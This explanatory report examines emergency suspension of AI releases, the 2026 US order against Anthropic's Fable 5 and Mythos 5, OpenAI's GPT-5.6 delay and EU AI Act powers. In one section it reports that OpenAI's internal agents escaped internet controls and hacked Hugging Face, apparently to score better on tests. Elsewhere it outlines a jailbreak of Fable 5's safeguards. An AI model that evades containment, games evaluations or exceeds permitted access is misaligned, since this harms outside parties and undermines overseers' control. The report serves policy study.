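# Emergency suspension of new AI releases as a regulatory tool

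## What it means to suspend new AI releases in an emergency

An emergency suspension of AI releases is a temporary, legally binding order that stops developers from making new AI systems available while an authority investigates an incident or a newly found danger. Regulators in other industries have long used emergency halts, most visibly when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash. The idea is recent for AI, and most of the law that would implement it exists only as bills and recommendations.

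An emergency suspension suits a situation in which an AI system has done harm, or come close to it, and nobody yet knows why. Other systems that may have the same fault are days or weeks from release. The fault may lie in a training method that several developers share, a safeguard that users have learned to get around, or one company's careless testing. Waiting for investigators to finish may let the fault spread to millions of users, but suspending releases at once may delay harmless products, some of them useful, on little more than a guess. A suspension gives investigators time, but it does not find or repair the fault.

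A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A release is any step that makes a model, or a new version of one, available to someone outside the company that developed it, whether the public or a few selected customers. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used in training, by cost, or by the developer's revenue.

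### The parts of the definition

A suspension legally binds the developer, so a delay that a company accepts at the government's request is not a suspension. In early summer 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model because the US government asked it to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, reports that the delay was based on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest.

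A suspension also needs a trigger, which consists of an event and a standard of evidence that the authority must meet before it acts. It needs a condition for ending it too, either something that the developer or the investigators must show or a period that must pass. The AI Regulator Act, a bill that Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch presented in September 2026, would allow a suspension of a risky model's public distribution for up to six months, according to Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026).

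### Recall, shutdown, moratorium and approval

Four other legal tools can keep an AI system from its users, and news reports often use their names loosely. They differ from suspension, and from each other, in what they stop, what triggers them, how long they last and who must prove what.

| Tool | What it stops | What sets it off | How long it lasts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | New releases | An incident or imminent danger | Until the lifting condition or a time limit | The authority must show grounds for the halt; the developer may then have to show that the danger is over |
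| Recall | Use of a system already released | A defect or harm in that system | Often for good, unless the developer repairs the system | The authority must show that the system is unsafe or unlawful |
| Shutdown | A running system, released or not | Danger from its operation, such as loss of control | Until the danger passes | The authority must show the danger, sometimes only after the system has stopped |
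| Moratorium | A whole category of activity, such as training above a threshold | A political decision; no incident needed | Until a date or condition in the law, possibly for years | Nobody has to prove anything about a particular system |
| Pre-release approval | Every covered release that lacks permission | The developer's wish to release | Indefinitely, as a standing rule | The developer must show that the model meets the standard |

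A suspension does not affect AI systems already in use or the products that other companies have built on them, whereas a recall removes them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act expressly requires authorities to take measures such as market recall only after serious incidents with "high-risk" systems, a legal category based largely on a system's purpose. The European Commission can decide whether to take comparable steps against the most powerful general-purpose models.

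Real orders can mix the types. The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline worked as a recall, because customers were already using both models, but it was temporary, like a suspension. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses the order as a use of export control law. Aircraft groundings are similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2019 emergency order on the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 stopped flights by aircraft that airlines already owned. A halt to new AI releases is milder than a grounding, and anyone comparing the two should allow for that.

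An emergency shutdown can cover a developer's internal work as well as its releases. In November 2026 a California state report recommended giving officials this power. They could order a halt if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model, and the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would have to prepare measures that go well beyond halting releases, including stopping training runs and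 disabling autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as browsers and code), according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

A moratorium needs no incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, for instance, would pause advanced development until a new federal department had its staff and its safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The same bill would require federal approval before any advanced model reached the public, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports, so a single statute can contain more than one of these tools. (In US politics "AI moratorium" also names a different matter, a proposed ban on state AI laws such as the one that Government Technology reported in President Trump's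 2025 spending package.)

Suspension differs from approval most in who bears the burden of proof. Under an approval rule, the developer has to justify each release, and the model stays unreleased if the authority does nothing. Under a suspension power, releases are lawful until the authority acts, and it needs grounds to do so.

How much that protects developers depends on whether a court rules before or after the halt. Anthropic, the target of the June order, has since circulated a draft bill that would require the US Commerce Department to bring its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt a release. The release would have to risk more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. In California's scheme, the halt takes effect at once and the developer has to go to court to lift it. A mistaken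 halt is less likely if a judge rules first, as Anthropic proposes, but a release could go ahead while the judge is deciding. California's scheme prevents that, but the developer bears the harm from any mistaken halt until a court lifts it.

A suspension can also become an approval requirement. If an authority halts every release, sets no time limit and demands proof of safety before it lifts the order, developers need permission to release anything, whatever the order is called. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this complaint about current US practice, arguing that the government disclaims any pre-release vetting regime while keeping informal means of preventing a release or pulling a model from the market.

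### A safety patch to a released model

Suppose an authority suspends all releases after researchers publish a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer then retrains the model to resist the jailbreak. Offering the new version to customers is a release, so the order prevents the developer from delivering the fix.

Legislators have already had to address when a changed system counts as a new one. An existing California rule on training-data disclosure applies each time a developer publicly releases a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" of one, according to the state's bill digest as published by CalMatters. A suspension with the same wording would allow small patches and block large ones, and each patch could lead to a dispute over whether it was substantial. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter.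 According to The Standard, nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Read literally, that would prohibit retraining a model to resist a new jailbreak.

An exemption for changes that only restrict what a system will do would solve most of the problem. The authority would have to check these changes, because a developer can put a safety fix and a new ability into the same version. The order would also have to count a change in safeguards as a "new version", even if the trained model stays the same. Perez explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. A developer that switched off such classifiers for the public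 would release abilities it had earlier judged too dangerous for general use, without training anything new.

### The widening of a limited preview

Developers often give a model to a few customers before they offer it to everyone. Under the definition used here, this preview is already a release, and its customers' access is an existing deployment, which a suspension does not affect. Adding a customer after the order, however, would newly make the model available to that person, so the consistent reading is that a suspension bars the developer from adding customers to the preview.

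What counts as a release may depend on the statute. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The text at Counsel Stack excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview for outside testers might therefore not count as deployment, and the model would first be deployed when it opened to ordinary customers. A suspension would cover that opening whether or not the preview counted as deployment.

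An order that stops a developer from adding customers might not cover growth through existing ones. A company with preview access may build a product on the model and offer it to its own users. The model may then reach millions of people without the developer adding anyone to its list. An authority that wants to prevent this has to prohibit it explicitly in the order.

### The publication of weights

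A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once they are published, anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer. Other models are usually released through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, which can cut off access. Published weights can't be cut off this way, and according to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

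Suspending the release of a model's weights achieves most before they are published and very little afterwards. Wrongly delaying publication is also a less serious mistake than wrongly allowing it, because the delay ends when the order does, while publication is permanent. If a six-month suspension expires before investigators have found the cause of the emergency, a developer that hosts its own model can release it and withdraw it if trouble follows. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so it is safer to lift a suspension on their release when the evidence supports doing so than on a fixed date.

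Delay also has a drawback here, because defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed an attack on its systems in July 2026, it used its own open-source models, according to OpenAI (2026). A suspension would let defenders keep the models they already have but hold back better ones. If the order covers only the original developer, other people who have a model's weights might also still be able to modify them and publish the result.

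### A model used only inside its developer

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of the last case. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. During the tests, AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the tests. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

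Early reports, including DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had escaped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later attributed the breach mainly to a research model used only inside the company, and said GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. According to Perez's summary of their report, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review is only a partial check on OpenAI's account.

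A halt on releases alone would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI described the main model as a prototype "never intended for public release", so a suspension would have forbidden something the company had no plan to do. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request until around 9 July, a rough trial of a suspension, and the delay did not interrupt internal testing. The company's timeline shows agents in internal runs gaining internet access they should not have had as early as 26 May, and again on 8 July.

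OpenAI also ran these internal tests without some of the safeguards it applies to released products. The company's own measurements, made after the event, found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. If that figure is even roughly right, a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover the stage at which a model may be most dangerous.

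A shutdown order could in principle have covered the tests, but only if someone with the power to issue it had known about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May and that the company failed to act on several such signs. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but that requirement falls far short of letting an outside authority stop a running test.

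A suspension might still have been useful after the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in it, and OpenAI traced the agents' conduct partly to habits that its training had reinforced, such as cheating to get a higher score. An authority could reasonably have held back OpenAI's next releases until it knew whether they shared those habits.

### What a suspension power has to settle

Anyone drafting such a power must decide who holds it. DW reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security the authority to order shutdowns. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would be the only federal body able to stop a release. States also want a role, but they may lose it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a bill in September that would let the federal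 government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

The trigger for a suspension has to be broad enough to cover incidents that nobody foresaw. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" largely covers incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI reported no injuries from the Hugging Face breach, so the breach would probably qualify only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, and lawyers could dispute whether that clause applies.

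The hardest choice in the first days may be how widely the suspension should apply. Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agents they were. An authority acting then would have had no basis for singling out one developer, so it could only have halted releases from every frontier developer or from none. It would also have had to say what should happen to existing deployments that might share the fault, and to the businesses that depended on them.

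The next element of a suspension is the process for reviewing and lifting it, which determines who can challenge the order, how soon, and what evidence ends it. Lawmakers have given this element the least thought. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume.

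## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in response to a request rather than an order, and the effects on users were very different.

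### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic had earlier warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. On 9 June it released a new Mythos-class model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had the earlier preview, including Apple, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). These organisations were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Fable 5 went to the public and was available the same day through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. When the order came three days later, other companies' products were already running on Fable 5.

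The main difference between the two forms was Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards.

Anthropic said at launch that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It claimed that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

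Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. But in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for the pause only after hearing about the jailbreak.

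### From a warning to an order

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It may not have been acting on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

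Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision. The two sides disagree about what the government asked for and how long it waited. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat.

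Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on the Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

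The order did not bar Americans in the US from using either model, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were. Export rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. That includes a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, whose internet connection would not reveal her status. Many people also reached Fable 5 through another company's software, which sent their requests to Anthropic automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that even these indirect uses could count as exports. To cut off only foreign users, Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of its customers' employees and of those customers' own customers. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to build such a check.

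Anthropic's other models, including the somewhat weaker Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, which reduced the disruption for customers who could switch. Politicians abroad still reacted strongly. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was taken offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. European governments had no part in the decision and could not appeal it.

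### The dispute over the evidence

The government never set out its case in one place. Lutnick's letter contained a legal ground but almost no facts. The rest came from unnamed officials and Sacks's posts, and their reasons are not very consistent with one another.

Sacks mainly cited the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to remarks quoted by Rozenshtein. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The official who spoke to Axios on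 12 June gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

Each reason requires a different way of ending the halt. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, and it could screen its customers more closely if officials were worried about foreign intelligence, but it couldn't speed up the defence of government computers. As long as officials maintained all of these reasons, the company couldn't know what would satisfy them.

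Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak limited to specific circumstances. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws. It said these flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

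Anthropic published fuller results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic had left out of its first statement. Anthropic named eight models that had tried this task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

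Those were the company's own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake, but independent specialists supported it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by the Tuesday. They included the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only defensive work and that GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Kimi could do the same work. They also worried about the effect on defenders, who use such models to find flaws before attackers do. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*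 (2026).

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026) reports that the security leaders called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government's best argument starts from Anthropic's claim, because if Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter, any hole in the filter is worrying, however little has come through it so far. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

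This argument depends on evidence that someone could widen the hole, and the government has published none. What Amazon found seems to have been as minor as Anthropic said, and the company's tests and the specialists' letter support that. The government's own testers may agree, though the public knows their opinion only through Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so of the original safeguards, the technical case for the order was weak.

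Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That makes CAISI's view of the original safeguards even more important, since both sides of the argument rely on the office.

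Anthropic's broadest argument was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because every model has such weaknesses. That is true of a standard that covers every model, but officials had a more limited one in mind. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model crossing that level would have to go through the government first. The standard therefore exempted older models but covered the next generation from every leading developer, and GPT-5.6 was ready two weeks later.

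Some observers suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any link, and Commerce later settled the matter quickly, which gives his denial some support. But because the order was private, applied to one company, and relied on undisclosed evidence, the government could not prove that it would have treated a competitor the same way.

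### An export control used as a recall

Export controls exist to stop sensitive goods and knowledge from reaching the wrong country. For most of their history they have applied to items that somebody hands over, such as a machine, a chip or a file of technical data. Lutnick relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

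He imposed the control through an "is informed" letter, a private notice with which Commerce can tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The duty begins at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

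The order had the effect of a recall. Anthropic had needed no licence to release Fable 5, but once the letter arrived, every use by a foreigner was potentially a crime until Commerce granted one. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the product from both. The government only had to tell the company that a licence was necessary. It did not have to show that the product was defective, as a safety regulator ordering a recall normally would.

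Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That rule concerns a defined list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

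Neither ground settles whether using a model over the internet is an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export control bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

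Commerce could respond that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology itself, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

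Rozenshtein thinks the government could make a stronger argument by treating dangerous answers as the controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items might include tools for a cyberattack. He called the legal authority plausible before the letter became public. But the letter restricts the models themselves and identifies no controlled items that their answers might help to make, so this argument fits the actual order poorly. The legal case is strongest for controlling the weights, but a control on those alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff and almost no customers.

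Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown report. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so courts had little time to consider the order.

The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The missing technical evidence now matters more. Outsiders have neither Amazon's report nor the risk evaluation that Kessler described, so they cannot check Anthropic's tests against the evidence that persuaded the government to act.

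### How the models came back

Negotiations began over the first weekend, when senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Talks continued almost daily.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

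Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because Anthropic knew who all its users were and the government could approve them by name. Lutnick could probably have written a similar exemption on 12 June, covering known American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. That would have let many cyber-defenders keep their access and allowed the company's whole staff to work on the repair. Rozenshtein had pointed out in the first days that a ban on foreign employees might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

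Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic does not report retraining the underlying model.

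Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. No such scale existed when officials had to judge Amazon's warning. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the June finding is right, the finding would have scored very low on the first measure.

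On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments he named in return: Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, though Anthropic needed longer to restore it on other companies' cloud services.

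Anthropic's commitments went well beyond the fault that prompted the order. A repaired classifier addressed the jailbreak, but while its best product was off the market, Anthropic also agreed to cooperate on future releases. That cooperation had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe to use on 30 June. Lutnick's public description of the outcome also suggests more than the end of an emergency. No US law required anyone to approve Fable 5, but he wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

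### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary route

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return. OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, limited the first release to what it called a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, which implies more government control than OpenAI's wording does.

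OpenAI presented the limit as a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal in OpenAI's view. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the government's reviews unsustainable. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

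The GPT-5.6 delay was much milder for users than the Anthropic order, though it lasted nearly as long. The public had never had GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a tool they were already using. The delay's effects were closer to those of a suspension than the Anthropic order's were, but there had been no incident involving GPT-5.6 to investigate, and OpenAI was free to refuse because the delay had no legal force.

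OpenAI may not have been entirely free to refuse the request. The request rested on a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, which President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic's two best models taken offline two weeks earlier, after what officials described as a refusal to cooperate. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, concludes that orders like the one to Anthropic make the voluntary scheme coercive in practice.

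An informal request is also harder to challenge. Legion could ask a judge to cancel the Commerce order because it was a formal order whose legal basis lawyers could dispute. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had no government order to challenge, only OpenAI's decision.

### Speed, reach and procedure

The government issued a binding order about a day after Amazon's warning. It could act that fast because no judge had to agree and, as Kessler confirmed, no other department had to sign off. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency, because a jailbreak that gave attackers Mythos's full abilities could do great damage in a week.

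Outside checks on the order moved far more slowly. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June, but by then Lutnick was already restoring Mythos 5 on terms he had negotiated with Anthropic. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters need no such review, which leaves open whether a letter that also relies on section 4817 is exempt.

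The order was also both too broad and too narrow for its apparent purpose. It cut off Americans' access to the models, although it did not mention Americans, and it left available other models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could do everything Amazon had reported. The request to OpenAI affected only one unreleased model and interrupted no existing service. The request could be this limited because officials raised their concerns before the release and OpenAI was willing to wait. A government does not have that option if it discovers a danger after release or if the company refuses.

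No standard published beforehand specified how serious a jailbreak of Anthropic's models had to be to warrant an order, or what OpenAI had to show about GPT-5.6 before its public release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability does not benefit security and is bad for investors. When asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

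Anthropic's models are available again, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. He did not say which circumstances would count, and he promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed commitments are secret, so a customer building a product on Fable 5 cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them.

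## Which governments can order a halt today

The US government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 because Congress has never passed a law on stopping an AI model. The European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam have such laws. Most let an authority act against one system or service that people already use, once the authority has found a breach or a danger. They give authorities much less control over a model that its developer has not yet released.

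### The European Commission and general-purpose models

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

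A case normally starts with a request for information. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

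If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office may do so to check that the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by sending a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

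The European Commission's power to order a halt comes from *Article 93* of the EU AI Act. The Commission may ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article uses the word "request", but Perez notes that the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

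It is less clear how much evidence the Commission needs. Before it asks a developer to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so read literally, it makes these harsher measures easier to justify. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction or recall as the most extreme response to a breach or a serious systemic risk, and a court would probably expect strong evidence for it.

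Article 93 doesn't provide for an interim order during an investigation, and it doesn't specify how long a restriction lasts or how it ends. The Commission may talk with the developer before it requests anything. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Anthropic's dispute with the US government ended in a similar bargain.

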